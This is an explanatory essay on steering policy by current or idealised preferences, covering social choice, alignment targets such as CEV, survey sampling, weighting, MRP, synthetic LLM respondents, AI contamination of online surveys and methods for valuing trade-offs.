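# Guiding policy by what people want now: stepwise methods compared with idealised targets

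## Current preferences, idealised preferences and the choice between them

Governments, public bodies and companies that build artificial intelligence often try to guide their decisions by what a population wants. They can estimate what people want now, change policy a little in that direction, and then estimate again. Or they can first work out a complete ideal, such as what everyone would want if they knew the relevant facts and had thought them through, and steer policy towards that. Political philosophers have argued over versions of this choice for half a century, and AI researchers for about two decades.

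### What a preference is

In philosophy and economics, a preference is a comparison from somebody's point of view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the standard form as "agent A prefers X to Y", where the agent can be one person or a collective. A preference differs from liking, which can involve only one item, and from the claim that X is simply better than Y, which doesn't refer to an agent.

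An outsider can ask a person what they prefer, which gives a stated preference, or infer it from what they choose, which gives a revealed preference. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices alone, without reference to mental states. Economists have largely not gone that far. One problem is that choices depend on what people believe as well as on what they want. Choices also depend on which other options are available. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Erna, a polite dinner guest who turns down the last apple in the basket but would have taken it had there also been an orange. Her choices in the two cases imply opposite rankings of an apple against nothing, and an observer has to know about manners to make sense of them.

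Suppose a friend asks her host for orange juice. The host knows that the juice has gone off, but the friend does not. Her current preference is for juice over water. A current preference is what a person favours now, with present beliefs and without added information or reflection. If the host tells her about the juice and she asks for water instead, she has formed an informed preference, which is what a person favours after a real process of learning or discussion. If the host says nothing and brings water because he has concluded that she would want it if she knew, he has acted on an idealised preference, which is what a person would favour under hypothetical conditions such as full information and perfect reasoning.

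The informed and the idealised preference agree here, but they can differ. If the host told her the facts, the friend might drink the juice anyway because it is only a day past its date and she hates waste. An idealised preference depends on somebody's model of a person who does not exist. A host who relied on such a model and guessed that she would refuse the juice would then have been wrong, and she would have had no chance to correct him. Telling her also has a weakness, because an informed preference depends on the process that produced it. The friend may answer differently if the host shouts "poison" than if he mentions the date.

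That imaginary person can be much like the real one or very different. In everyday life the difference is small. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a reference page on an AI proposal, gives the example of a friend who asks for orange juice when the fridge holds only lemonade, so it is helpful to bring lemonade. Philosophers have idealised much further. Richard Arneson's "ideally considered" preferences, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes as its example, are the ones a person would have after thorough deliberation with all the pertinent information, "in a calm mood, while thinking clearly and making no reasoning errors". According to the entry, there seems to be no easy way to work out these preferences from someone's actual preferences and circumstances.

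### From one person to a group

When politicians and newspapers say that a city wants more buses or a country wants lower taxes, they attribute a preference to a population, which has no mind of its own to compare the options. A collective preference is a ranking or set of priorities that somebody derives from the members' preferences using a rule, called an aggregation rule. List (2013), in *Social choice theory*, describes the field that studies these rules as a cluster of models and results about turning individual inputs, such as votes or judgments, into collective outputs.

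The result depends on the rule as well as on the members. Say the host now has seven guests and can open only one carton. Three guests rank orange first, apple second and grape last. Two rank apple first, then grape, then orange. The last two rank grape first, then apple, then orange. If the host counts first choices, orange wins with three against two and two. If he compares the juices in pairs, apple wins, beating orange by four to three and grape by five to two. Both counts use the same preferences, accurately reported. Arbital has a gentler rule for two guests, in which the host brings a juice they both like. If there is none, he tosses a coin to decide which guest to favour, and brings a juice that guest likes and the other doesn't much mind. This rule could give a different answer from either of the other two.

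A deeper difficulty is that a collective preference may lack properties that every member's preferences have, as *Social Choice Theory* in the Encyclopedia of Complexity and Systems Science points out. The best-known result is the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem that, with more than two options, no rule that meets a short list of reasonable-looking conditions can turn every set of consistent individual rankings into a consistent collective one. Some readers, following the political scientist William Riker, conclude that government by the will of the people is an incoherent illusion. Others reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*, that nobody can reasonably demand all of Arrow's conditions at once. The milder reading is enough for someone who only wants guidance on policy. "What the population wants" is shorthand for the result under a particular rule,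 and whoever reports it should name the rule.

Idealising the members first does not solve this problem, because their preferences may still conflict. Seven guests who know everything about juice, for example, may still disagree about grape juice. Vallinder's *Preferences*, an outline for a thesis on what fully informed people would value, includes a separate chapter on the case where those people's preferences still conflict.

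### The stepwise method

A city council that wants to run its buses as residents would like could use the stepwise method, repeating the following steps.

1. The council measures current preferences. It surveys a sample of residents (stated preferences) and counts who rides which route at what fare (revealed preferences).
2. It informs people. A smaller sample spends a weekend with the costs, the timetables and each other, and then answers the questions again.
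3. It combines the answers into a collective ranking by an aggregation rule, preferably one it chose before seeing the answers.
4. It chooses a step. It sets the present timetable beside a few close variants, such as a later last bus or a slightly higher fare, and picks one that ranks above the present timetable and that it can undo.
5. It acts, by running the new timetable.
6. It measures again, and the loop restarts from wherever things now stand.

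The fourth stage makes this an incremental method, meaning one that compares the present policy with nearby alternatives, takes a limited step and then reassesses. No one needs to know what the best possible bus network looks like. Much real policymaking skips the second stage and goes straight from the opinion poll to the decision. This is still a stepwise method, but it uses only current preferences.

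Measuring again after a step shows whether it did what people hoped and whether their preferences have changed. For example, residents who have had a late bus for a year may have arranged their evenings around it, and may now rank it far higher than they did in a questionnaire before it started running.

A stepwise method can get stuck at a local peak, a state that is better than every state one step away but worse than some further off. Suppose all the council's routes run through the centre, and every small change makes the service a bit worse, although a completely different grid would suit most people better.

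### Starting from the ideal

The alternative begins with an idealised target, which is a full description of either the best end state or the procedure that defines it. A council could describe the end state by drawing the perfect grid on a map. If it instead resolves to build "whatever network residents would choose if they were fully informed", it has described a procedure and still has to find out what that procedure yields.

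Either way, the target governs the choice of steps. A step counts as progress if it brings the city closer to the target or lies on a path to it, even if it leaves passengers worse off for a while. The council tears up the old routes and accepts two bad years to get the grid. Hankins, Muldoon and Wiens (2026), in *Pursuing social progress*, describe the choice as a basic trade-off. Piecemeal improvement offers steady gains but may end at a local peak or lead away from the ideal, while pursuing the ideal offers the highest peak eventually but may bring losses on the way. They also complain, fairly, that theorists have said little about how large either drawback is. Without some idea of their sizes, the trade-off doesn't favour either approach.

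### Where the contrast comes from

In political philosophy, the dispute goes back to John Rawls, who argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that theorists should first work out the principles of a perfectly just society, which then serve as a long-term goal for reform. Amartya Sen replied that reformers can identify improvements without knowing what perfect justice looks like. John Simmons objected that such improvements may lead away from perfect justice, and Gerald Gaus set out the trade-off between making them and pursuing the ideal. Barrett (2026), in *Ideal and Non-Ideal Theory*, distinguishes using an ideal as a benchmark for judging which arrangements are more just from using it as a target for long-term reform. A person can accept one use and reject the other.

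The second dispute is about what a very powerful AI should pursue. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV), Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that the AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and reasoned better, where those wishes agree. Goertzel (2010) proposed a rival, *Coherent Aggregated Volition* (CAV), which looks for a consistent set of goals and beliefs close to those people hold now. He said he would be extremely wary of any being that extrapolated his wishes and then told him the result was what he really wanted. He hoped that CAV would summarise humanity and then change along with it.

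### Three questions that run together

Arguments on both sides tend to mix up which preferences have authority, which ones anybody can measure, and how large a step to take.

The authority of preferences is a moral question about whose wants, and in what condition, give a government or a machine a reason to act. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, finds it unclear why revealed preferences should have any authority. People choose things that harm them, out of ignorance or addiction. They also have preferences about how other people live, some of them malicious. And people who have had very little learn to want very little, so a policy that follows their choices may keep them where they are. Gabriel then considers what a person would want if rational and informed. He calls these "informed preferences", but they are idealised, since his account doesn't require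 anyone to actually learn anything. Following them would avoid many mistakes but would not rule out cruelty, because full information and efficient reasoning are compatible with any goal. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) gives a more radical answer. It argues that people construct their preferences out of values, norms and reasons, so preferences are useful evidence about those things but the wrong thing to aim at in themselves, even when perfectly idealised.

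Current preferences are the easiest to measure, but even they are difficult. Gabriel notes that many different goals would explain the same observed behaviour, and that choices say little about situations people rarely face, such as emergencies. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) adds an example from the training of language models. Developers commonly adjust these systems using people's ratings of their answers, and the technique treats every rating alike, whether it reflects a deep moral commitment or a passing taste. Developers therefore can't tell from the ratings alone how much weight a preference deserves. Informed preferences take more work to measure, since somebody has to run the weekend with the timetables. Nobody can observe idealised preferences, so anyone who wants them has to pass observed preferences through a corrective filter, which somebody has to design.

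The preferences with the better claim to authority are often harder to measure, and people mistake that difficulty for a reason to think they matter less. Whether we can measure a preference, or have a large and tidy dataset on it, is no guide to whether it matters.

The size of a policy step does not depend on whether current or idealised preferences guide it. A government that scraps its currency a month after a narrow referendum follows current preferences in one very large step. Another government could believe that only idealised preferences count, admit that it has a poor idea of what they are, and move in small steps. Yudkowsky's views illustrate this separation. He wanted a superintelligence to act on extrapolated wishes, yet he warned that a helpful human should not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, because people are bad at it and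 too fond of interfering with others for their own good. He doubts the competence and motives of the person extrapolating, without disputing the authority of the extrapolated wish.

The two approaches can be mixed. Goertzel favoured teaching people to reflect more on their goals and beliefs before combining them, which brings an aggregate of present wishes some way towards an idealised one. Some of the philosophers whom Hankins and colleagues discuss keep an ideal but treat it as provisional and revise it with experience. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), an essay on the arrival of AI far more capable than people, proposes aiming for a good waystation, a society with low risk of catastrophe, many options still open and better ways of deliberating, from which people could work out where to go next. It rejects both aiming for a fixed end state and solving only the most urgent problem. Arbital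 advises giving the first advanced AI limited tasks and leaving CEV, the idealised target, for the second.

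## Estimating opinion across a whole population

The stepwise method begins by measuring current preferences, but a council can rarely survey every resident, so it surveys some and infers what the others would have answered. This inference can go wrong in several ways, and surveying more people fixes only one of them.

### From a sample to an estimate

The standard approach is random sampling, in which a pollster picks people by chance from a list of the whole population. Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, recruits its panel by post. According to its *Methodology* (2026) for an autumn survey, it writes to a random selection of households from the US Postal Service's address file, which covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population. Within each household it picks the adult with the next birthday, so the keenest person can't just volunteer.

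A random sample still differs from the population by luck. The usual measure of this sampling error is the standard error, roughly the typical gap between the sample's figure and the true one. For a simple random sample of $n$ people, of whom a share $p$ say yes, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If 58% of 1,000 people say yes, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many people. Pollsters usually publish a margin of error of about two standard errors, which should cover the true value in 95% of samples. Pew's survey of 5,062 people had a margin of error of 1.6 points, so its standard error was about 0.8 points, half that of the sample of 1,000.

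The margin of error covers only the error that comes from choosing people at random. It doesn't cover the error that comes from people deciding whether to answer. Of the panel members Pew invited to that survey, 87% answered, but the response rate was 3% counting everyone it had originally approached, including those who never joined the panel or later left it. If the people who answer differ from those who don't on the subject of the survey, the estimate will be off however large the sample.

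Pollsters' main remedy is weighting, which means counting some respondents more and others less until the sample matches the population on known characteristics. Suppose the council asks 1,000 residents whether they want a later last bus. Graduates make up 60% of the sample but only 35% of the city. Among the graduates 70% say yes, and among everyone else 40% do. The raw figure is

$$0.60 \times 70\% + 0.40 \times 40\% = 58\%$$

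With the city's true shares in place of the sample's, it becomes

$$0.35 \times 70\% + 0.65 \times 40\% = 50.5\%$$

Each graduate now counts as 0.58 of a person and each non-graduate as 1.63. The raw figure had a bias of 7.5 points, nearly five times the standard error of 1.6. If the council had recruited 100,000 people with the same excess of graduates, the standard error would have fallen to 0.16 points but the raw figure would still have been 58%, so the council would have been much more confident in a wrong number. The correction also changes the decision, because 58% looks like a comfortable majority, whereas at 50.5% the council can't tell whether a majority wants the bus.

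Real surveys weight on many characteristics at once. Pew first weights each person by their chance of being recruited, then adjusts the weights to match population benchmarks. It then trims the most extreme weights, because a few people with very large weights would make the results vary too much from sample to sample.

All of this assumes that, within each group, the people who answer resemble those who don't. Suppose that non-graduates who ride the bus are more likely to fill in a survey about buses, and that true support among all non-graduates is 30%. True support across the city is then 44%. Weighting by education still gives 50.5%, and the council couldn't detect the error from its data.

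Elections are one of the few cases where anybody can check poll estimates against an actual result. Pew Research Center's *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (2026) compared polls with results in 27 American races for governor and senator. The polls understated the Democrats' margin by about 4 points on average, and by 8 to 9 points in Texas and Georgia. A margin is the gap between two parties, so an error of 4 points means about 2 points on each party's share. Democratic supporters had been more willing than Republicans to take surveys, which on its own would have made the polls overstate the Democrats' margin.

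Weighting may be part of the problem. By 2024 almost 70% of national election polls weighted on party or past vote, according to Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), a newsletter on survey methods. This has made recent polls modestly more accurate, but it can also make the electorate look too much like the previous one, which is a concern for anyone who measures opinion repeatedly to detect change. A council measuring support for a bus service doesn't have to predict who will vote, as an election pollster does, but it will never have an election result to check its estimate against.

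### Estimates for small areas

A sample large enough to estimate opinion across a country can be far too small to estimate it in each part. A survey of 1,000 Americans has on average about two respondents in each of the 435 congressional districts. The most common way to deal with this is multilevel regression and post-stratification (MRP), which Andrew Gelman and Thomas Little proposed in 1997. Suppose the council wants a figure for each of its 20 wards.

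First, a statistician fits a regression that predicts each respondent's answer from a few characteristics, such as age band, education and ward. A basic version, adapted from *Using leave-one-out cross-validation (LOO) in a multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) workflow* (2022), is

$$\Pr(y_i = 1) = \text{logit}^{-1}\left(\beta + \sum_{k} \alpha^{(k)}_{\ell[i]}\right), \qquad \alpha^{(k)}_{\ell} \sim \text{normal}(0, \sigma^{(k)})$$

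Here $y_i$ is 1 if person $i$ wants the bus, and $\beta$ sets the general level of support. Each $\alpha^{(k)}$ adjusts that level for the person's category on characteristic $k$. The inverse logit turns the total into a probability.

The right-hand part makes the regression multilevel by treating the 20 ward adjustments as draws from one bell curve, whose width, $\sigma$, is estimated from the data. The fewer respondents a ward has, the less its estimate depends on their answers and the more it depends on those of similar people elsewhere. If four residents of one ward respond and three want the bus, the raw figure is 75%, but the model might put the ward's support at 54%.

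Next, the statistician uses the fitted model to predict support for every combination of characteristics. Four age bands, two levels of education and 20 wards make 160 combinations, or cells, including some that contain no respondents.

The last step is post-stratification. The statistician takes the number of residents in each cell, $N_j$, from the census and averages the predictions $\hat{\pi}_j$ over the cells that belong to area $S$:

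$$\hat{\theta}_S = \frac{\sum_{j \in S} N_j \hat{\pi}_j}{\sum_{j \in S} N_j}$$

The estimate for a ward with 2,000 graduates at a predicted 66% and 6,000 non-graduates at a predicted 38% is 45%. The citywide weighted figure of 50.5% came from the same formula, with two cells and no regression.

*How Low Can You Go?* (2026) tested the accuracy of MRP by using it to estimate American trade union membership and comparing the results with the Current Population Survey, a large government survey of households. The state estimates were highly accurate. Estimates for congressional districts, added up to states, correlated above 0.99 with direct state estimates, but both sets came from MRP, so this shows consistency more than accuracy. In the few counties where the government survey had enough respondents for a reliable comparison, the two sources agreed closely. This is encouraging, but MRP is least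 needed in counties with plenty of respondents. Union membership is also a fact about a person's job, so success in estimating it doesn't guarantee success with opinions.

*Synthetic Area Weighting for Measuring Public Opinion in Small Areas* (2021) sets out two conditions under which small-area estimates are sound. People with the same measured characteristics must hold the same views on average wherever they live, and among people with the same characteristics, those who respond must resemble those who don't. The paper proposes a different estimator and finds that any errors it makes are of the same kind as MRP's.

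MRP does worst on small places that are unusual in ways nobody recorded, and those places are often the reason for wanting local figures. For example, residents of a ward might want the late bus because the evening shift at their hospital ends at half past eleven, a reason that neither age nor education captures. The ward adjustment would pick this up with 200 respondents in the ward, but with only four, the model would pull the ward's estimate towards the average and lose the hospital's effect. The 2022 paper on MRP workflow warns that if this pull is too strong and the area's sample is small, the model won't correct it.

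### Language models as respondents

Some companies now survey large language models instead of people. They give a model a description of a person, ask it to answer a questionnaire as that person would, and repeat this for thousands of descriptions. The results are called synthetic respondents or silicon samples. If the method worked, a government could measure opinion every day for very little money.

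Pew Research Center tested the idea by having an AI model answer survey questions as each of its panel members. Its *Methodology* (2026) describes repeating three surveys from early 2026, with between 3,398 and 6,700 simulated members in each. For each member, the model received the person's demographic details, voting record and ideology, 71 answers from an earlier survey about politics and values, and a short AI-written commentary on what these implied. It then answered one question at a time, with access to its earlier answers.

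Even with all that information, the synthetic results missed the human ones by an average of 12.4 points per question, as Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026) reports. The average error was 16.1 points for Republicans and 15.1 for Black adults, against 11.9 for college graduates. People who had not been to college and people who rarely use the internet also came out badly. The model tended to turn a common view within a group into a nearly universal one:

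| Group and view | Real people | AI doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Hispanic adults at least somewhat likely to follow the World Cup | 42% | 97% |
| Hispanic adults who call teaching Spanish in schools extremely important | 32% | 72% |
| Democrats who think billion-dollar fortunes are bad for the country | 45% | 86% |
| Republicans who would let police search anyone fitting a suspect's general description | 69% | over 90% |

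The same flattening appears across the whole population. In Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026), 98% of the doubles answered that China gains more than the United States from their trade, compared with 42% of real adults. Results also depended heavily on the model. Pew Research Center's *How synthetic polling results change based on the AI model* (2026) compared two models on one survey. Claude Opus 4.6 put dissatisfaction with the country's direction at 70%, close to the real 69%, while GPT-5.1 put it at 100%. But GPT-5.1 was nearly exact on whether the country's big problems have clear solutions, while Opus was off by about 30 points. A buyer of synthetic polls could not have known in advance which model to trust on each question.

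The stepwise method depends on noticing change, so the doubles' failure to detect it matters more than their average error. Real approval of President Trump fell from 37% in January 2026 to 34% in April. The doubles gave 46% both times, according to Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and 'timely and topical' questions* (2026). A model trained on older text will tend to reproduce the opinions the public held when that text was written.

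Pew added up simulated individuals, though it acknowledges that asking a model directly for the population's totals is generally more accurate. Newer models may also do better. *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* tested one. It was produced by Verasight, a firm that sells human surveys and so has a stake in the answer. Verasight had GPT-6 simulate 1,000 voters in each of 14 states and fixed the forecasts five weeks before the vote, so the model could not have read the results. The typical miss on the winning margin (the root-mean-square error) was 8.3 points, against 6.4 for polling averages from the same day. The synthetic forecasts picked 9 of the 14 winners and the polls picked 10. The gap is fairly small, but the simulated voters came from a population model that Verasight had calibrated to the 2024 results and to Pew's current figures on party identification,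 which come from surveying people. The method did worst with young people, independents and people who hadn't voted in 2024.

Accurate totals for each question would not be enough. A council may want to know whether the residents who want a late bus are the same ones who would accept a higher fare, and the totals don't show this. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, treated each person's answers to 100 questions as a point in space. They took the 95th percentile of the distances from real people to the nearest synthetic respondent, and divided it by the 95th percentile of the distances from real people to the nearest other real person. A score of 1 would mean that the synthetic sample covers the population as well as a second human sample does. Six models scored from 1.20 to 1.28 on one American survey and from 1.28 to 1.37 on another.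 A crude generator that drew each answer at random from the real totals, ignoring the person's other answers, scored closer to 1 than any of the models, at 1.16 and 1.25.

The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the crude generator had the real totals and they did not. Some matched or slightly outperformed the generator when they were larger or used more reasoning effort. None matched a simple statistical model that also reproduced the correlations between pairs of answers.

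In *Synthetic social data*, Ivetta, Moradbakhti and Calvo (2025) make perhaps the most useful comparison for somebody with a tight budget. They took 15 questions on economic views and wellbeing from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study, and put them to six models posing as residents of Argentina, Britain, China and the United States. They then measured how often small random groups of real respondents came closer to the true average than the models did. One respondent came closer 47.5% of the time, two did 60.8% of the time, and 16 did more than 86% of the time. The models were given only five facts about each person they imitated, far fewer than Pew supplied, but interviewing 16 people is still cheap.

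Outside the United States, errors also vary by group. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), a study of Singapore, cites earlier work there that found simulation was more accurate for people described as young, male, Chinese and Christian. For now, synthetic respondents look useful for testing a questionnaire before real people see it, but they are a poor substitute for real respondents, especially those from groups that a government might already be overlooking.

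### AI answers in surveys of people

Language models also turn up in surveys that are supposed to contain only people. Opt-in panels are the most vulnerable, because anyone can join online and be paid a small amount per survey. These panels had unreliable respondents even before AI. In Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026), researchers asked 11,114 opt-in respondents about things that almost nobody has done, such as using a social media platform that doesn't exist. One in ten claimed to have visited the International Space Station, and 18% failed at least one of the four checks. Dropping those respondents improved the data somewhat. Keeping only people who could be matched to voter records made the estimates slightly worse, because it mostly excluded honest people who didn't want to give their name and address.

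Bogus respondents also distort estimates for particular groups, since they often claim to be young or Hispanic. Pew Research Center's *Appendix* (2026) to the study cites an earlier Pew comparison in which errors for those two groups were nearly twice as large as for the population as a whole.

In November 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood presented an AI agent that could complete surveys on its own. In his abstract, reprinted in the DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025), he called language models a potentially existential threat to online survey research. In *Reply to Westwood* (2026), Rothschild, Barari and colleagues object that he conflated three things: a person using a chatbot to help with an answer, an agent that fills in a survey when given the link, and an agent that joins a panel, builds a history there and goes undetected. Westwood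 demonstrated the second, and in their view nobody has shown the third happening at scale. This limited objection seems right, though one co-author works for Prolific, a company that supplies online participants, and another used to advise it.

There is strong evidence that people use chatbots to help them answer surveys, but estimates of how many do so vary with who measures it and how. Zhang, Katoh and Pei (2025), in *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys*, compared seven survey studies from before and after ChatGPT's release and found a significant rise in AI-generated answers. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) cites a finding that 34% of participants on one large platform admitted using a language model for open-ended questions. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes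 a laboratory that saw signs of AI in up to 45% of submissions, including the sentence "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do".

*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* used a stricter test, logging the keystrokes of 928 Prolific participants in mid-2025, and found that about 9% had submitted text they could not have typed. The 45% is one laboratory's worst case, the 34% includes anyone who admits to any use, and the 9% includes only people whom the researchers caught despite measures to deter them. Most of this evidence concerns written answers, so tick-box surveys are less at risk.

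Fully automated respondents are harder to count, and the two broadest studies give different estimates. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* recruited 5,200 respondents through ten platforms. It detected agents in 11% to 16% of responses on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and in at most 1% on the other platforms. These agents looked more like old-fashioned bots than like language models. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* used a different set of tests on seven platforms, and between 6% and 41% of participants failed.

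There are reasons to doubt both results. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific funded the first study and supplied its detection tool, which it has not released to outside researchers. In the second, only 2.4% of people who took the tests in person failed them, but real people hurrying through paid surveys at home may fail more often. A team that had suspected bots in its own Prolific data concedes in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* that the signs it relied on, such as patterns in response times, were not good enough evidence.

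Both studies find large differences between platforms, so the choice of panel matters a lot. Recruiting by random selection avoids most of the problem. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A* (2026), Courtney Kennedy, who directs its methods, calculates that someone with five bot accounts on opt-in panels could in theory earn $30,000 a month. Nobody can enrol themselves in Pew's panel, and its members take fewer than two surveys a month on average. A member could still paste a question into a chatbot, but this would affect only that member's answers.

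### Wording and unsettled opinions

A survey can misreport what people want even if it reaches the right people and they answer honestly. In 1941 Donald Rugg published an experiment in which similar samples of Americans answered two versions of a question about public speeches against democracy. Of those with an opinion, 54% said that the government should forbid such speeches, while 75% said that it should not allow them. The two answers mean the same thing in practice, but the wording changed the result by 21 points, far more than sampling error would explain. The order of the options also matters, as does the type of task, since people sometimes choose one option over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected.

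One explanation is that many people have no settled view and make up an answer on the spot. The political scientist Philip Converse argued this in 1964, after finding that the same Americans, interviewed several times over four years, often changed their answers in a way that looked nearly random. He called such answers non-attitudes. In a later experiment, George Bishop and colleagues asked people in Cincinnati about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist, and about a third gave an opinion on it.

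Christopher Achen disputed Converse's conclusion in 1975, arguing that vague questions would produce the same instability even if people's views were stable. John Zaller and Stanley Feldman later proposed a middle position, in which people hold several conflicting considerations about an issue and answer from whichever comes to mind first. Better questions would solve much of the problem if Achen is right, but not if the council is trying to measure opinions that don't exist, as Converse concluded.

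Offering a "not sure" option helps separate the two groups. Pew Research Center's *How synthetic respondents express certainty and factual knowledge* (2026) found that real people chose it 16% of the time on opinion questions that offered it, while their AI doubles chose it 4% of the time, which is another reason to distrust the doubles. The option can also change how a result reads. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes an American survey in which 41% of respondents expected federal regulation of AI not to go far enough, 27% expected it to go too far, and roughly a third were unsure. Leaving out the unsure respondents would turn the 41% into a 60% majority.

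A council that measures opinion repeatedly can partly protect itself against wording effects by keeping the wording fixed. A bias that affects every round equally then cancels out when rounds are compared, so the council can trust the change in support more than the level. It can also test two wordings, each on half of its sample. If support for the late bus stays high under both, people probably want it. If support differs by 20 points, opinion is not firmly held, and the council would be unwise to treat either figure as a mandate.

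### Sampling the world

Some decisions, including those about advanced AI, affect everyone, but there is no list of everyone to sample from. Even the largest international surveys cover only some countries. The *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* (2025), from the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), covered 21 countries, which hold 63% of the world's population. It was conducted in 36 languages, and each translation is a new wording with its own risks. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries about AI at work, but they did so online, and Stanford HAI notes that their Nigerian respondents were more urban and better educated than Nigerians in general.

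Global Dialogues, a smaller recurring survey that Agnew describes for the Collective Intelligence Project, reaches about 1,000 respondents in more than 70 countries, an average of fewer than 15 per country. That may be enough for a rough world average if the respondents are typical of their countries, but each country's sample is far too small to estimate opinion there.

A world figure also depends on whether the pollster counts countries or people equally. Pew found that a median of 53% across 25 countries trusted the European Union to regulate AI. This median gives a small country as much weight as India, whereas counting people equally would give India about a sixth of the weight in a world total. Pollsters can weight responses either way if the sample includes the people concerned. They can count each of a few rural Nigerian respondents many times over, but weighting can't add people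 whom an online survey missed because they have no internet connection.

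## Estimating what people would give up for what

A council may know that about half its residents want a later last bus without knowing what they would give up for it. Some would pay a higher fare, while others want the bus only if it costs them nothing. Since nearly every policy means giving something up, the council needs to know how much of one thing residents would trade for another, as well as how many approve. Economists estimate these trade-offs from people's choices between hypothetical options, the prices they say they would pay, and what they actually do.

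### Choice experiments

In a discrete choice experiment, researchers describe options by the same few attributes, vary the attributes and ask people to choose. The council might offer a resident a 30-minute journey for £2 or a 20-minute journey for £3, then repeat the question with other numbers. The researchers work out what a minute is worth from the pattern of choices, so the resident never has to say.

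The usual tool is the logit model, which the economist Daniel McFadden developed for such choices in the 1970s. It gives each option a utility, a number for how attractive the option is to the person choosing. For a journey $j$ that takes $t_j$ minutes and costs $c_j$ pounds,

$$U_j = V_j + \varepsilon_j, \qquad V_j = \beta_t t_j + \beta_c c_j$$

The coefficients $\beta_t$ and $\beta_c$ show how much each extra minute and each extra pound matters. The last term, $\varepsilon_j$, covers everything the researchers can't observe, and they treat it as random. If these random terms are independent and follow a particular distribution (the type I extreme value), the probability that the person chooses journey $j$ is

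$$P_j = \frac{e^{V_j}}{\sum_k e^{V_k}}$$

A computer then finds the coefficients that make the observed choices most likely. Suppose they are −0.04 per minute and −0.20 per pound. The slow journey scores $-0.04 \times 30 - 0.20 \times 2 = -1.6$ and the fast one scores −1.4, so about 55% of residents should pick the fast one. If its fare rises to £4, both journeys score −1.6 and residents should split evenly. Ten minutes are therefore worth £2 to them, which is also what the ratio of the coefficients gives:

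$$\frac{\beta_t}{\beta_c} = \frac{-0.04}{-0.20} = £0.20 \text{ per minute} = £12 \text{ per hour}$$

The ratio is more trustworthy than either coefficient. If residents answer carelessly, the random part of their choices grows and both coefficients shrink towards zero, but the £12 ratio stays the same as long as the carelessness affects time and money equally.

The basic logit model is simple, but it can mispredict choices when some options are similar. Transport economists illustrate this with painted buses. Suppose half of a town's commuters drive and half take a blue bus. The operator then paints half its fleet red and changes nothing else. The model treats the red bus as a third option and predicts that a third of commuters will choose each, which means a third of drivers would switch to the bus. This error comes from assuming that the unobserved terms are independent, when people will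 dislike the same things about red buses as about blue ones. More elaborate versions of the model relax this assumption, and some also let the coefficients differ from person to person.

Differences between people matter most in how they value money. Two residents might dislike a minute on the bus equally, with a time coefficient of −0.04, while an extra pound matters less to the richer one, whose price coefficient is −0.10, than to the poorer one, whose coefficient is −0.40. By the same arithmetic, an hour is worth £24 to the richer resident and £6 to the poorer one. A council that simply added up willingness to pay would speed up the buses in the wealthy wards first. It could instead use one average value of time for everybody, as British transport appraisal does for commuting and leisure trips, or apply welfare weights, which set the social value of an extra pound for each person or group.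 Either option requires a moral judgement that can't be derived from the choice data.

### Asking for a price

In contingent valuation, researchers describe a change, such as a cleaner river or a late bus, and ask people directly whether they would pay a stated amount for it. The question is usually a yes-or-no vote on a tax, with different amounts for different respondents. If 70% of households would pay £10 a year for the late bus, 50% would pay £25 and 30% would pay £50, the median household's willingness to pay is £25 a year.

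The method became famous after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989. Most Americans would never visit that coast, so their spending could not show what its condition was worth to them. Richard Carson and colleagues, working for the state of Alaska, asked a national sample whether they would pay a one-off tax to prevent another such spill. The median household would pay about $31, which came to $2.8 billion across the country. Economists working for Exxon attacked the method, and the US government asked a panel led by Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow to judge it. The panel concluded in 1993 that careful studies could give courts a reasonable starting point for assessing damages, and it set strict rules for such studies.

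One worry was that people overstate what they would pay when they don't have to pay it. James Murphy and colleagues tested this in 2005 by pooling 28 studies that compared hypothetical with actual payments. The median ratio of hypothetical to actual payments was 1.35, so a typical study overstated willingness to pay by about a third. The mean ratio was 2.6 because a few studies overstated it by much more. Dividing every answer by 1.35 would be a poor correction, since the council can't tell whether its own survey is typical. Choice experiments have the same problem. If residents spend imaginary pounds too freely, the estimated price coefficient will be too small and the estimated value of an hour too large.

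People may also ignore the quantity they are asked to pay for. In a much-cited experiment published in 1993, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migratory birds from dying in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Respondents seem to have been expressing a general concern for birds, whatever the number saved. Carson objected that the interviewers had recruited people in shopping malls and had also described all three numbers as tiny shares of the bird population. He also listed more than 30 other tests, most of which found that people would pay more for larger quantities. This defence only partly succeeds, because a respondent who would pay 10% more for ten times as many birds passes the test, but a planner couldn't use that answer to decide how many birds to save.

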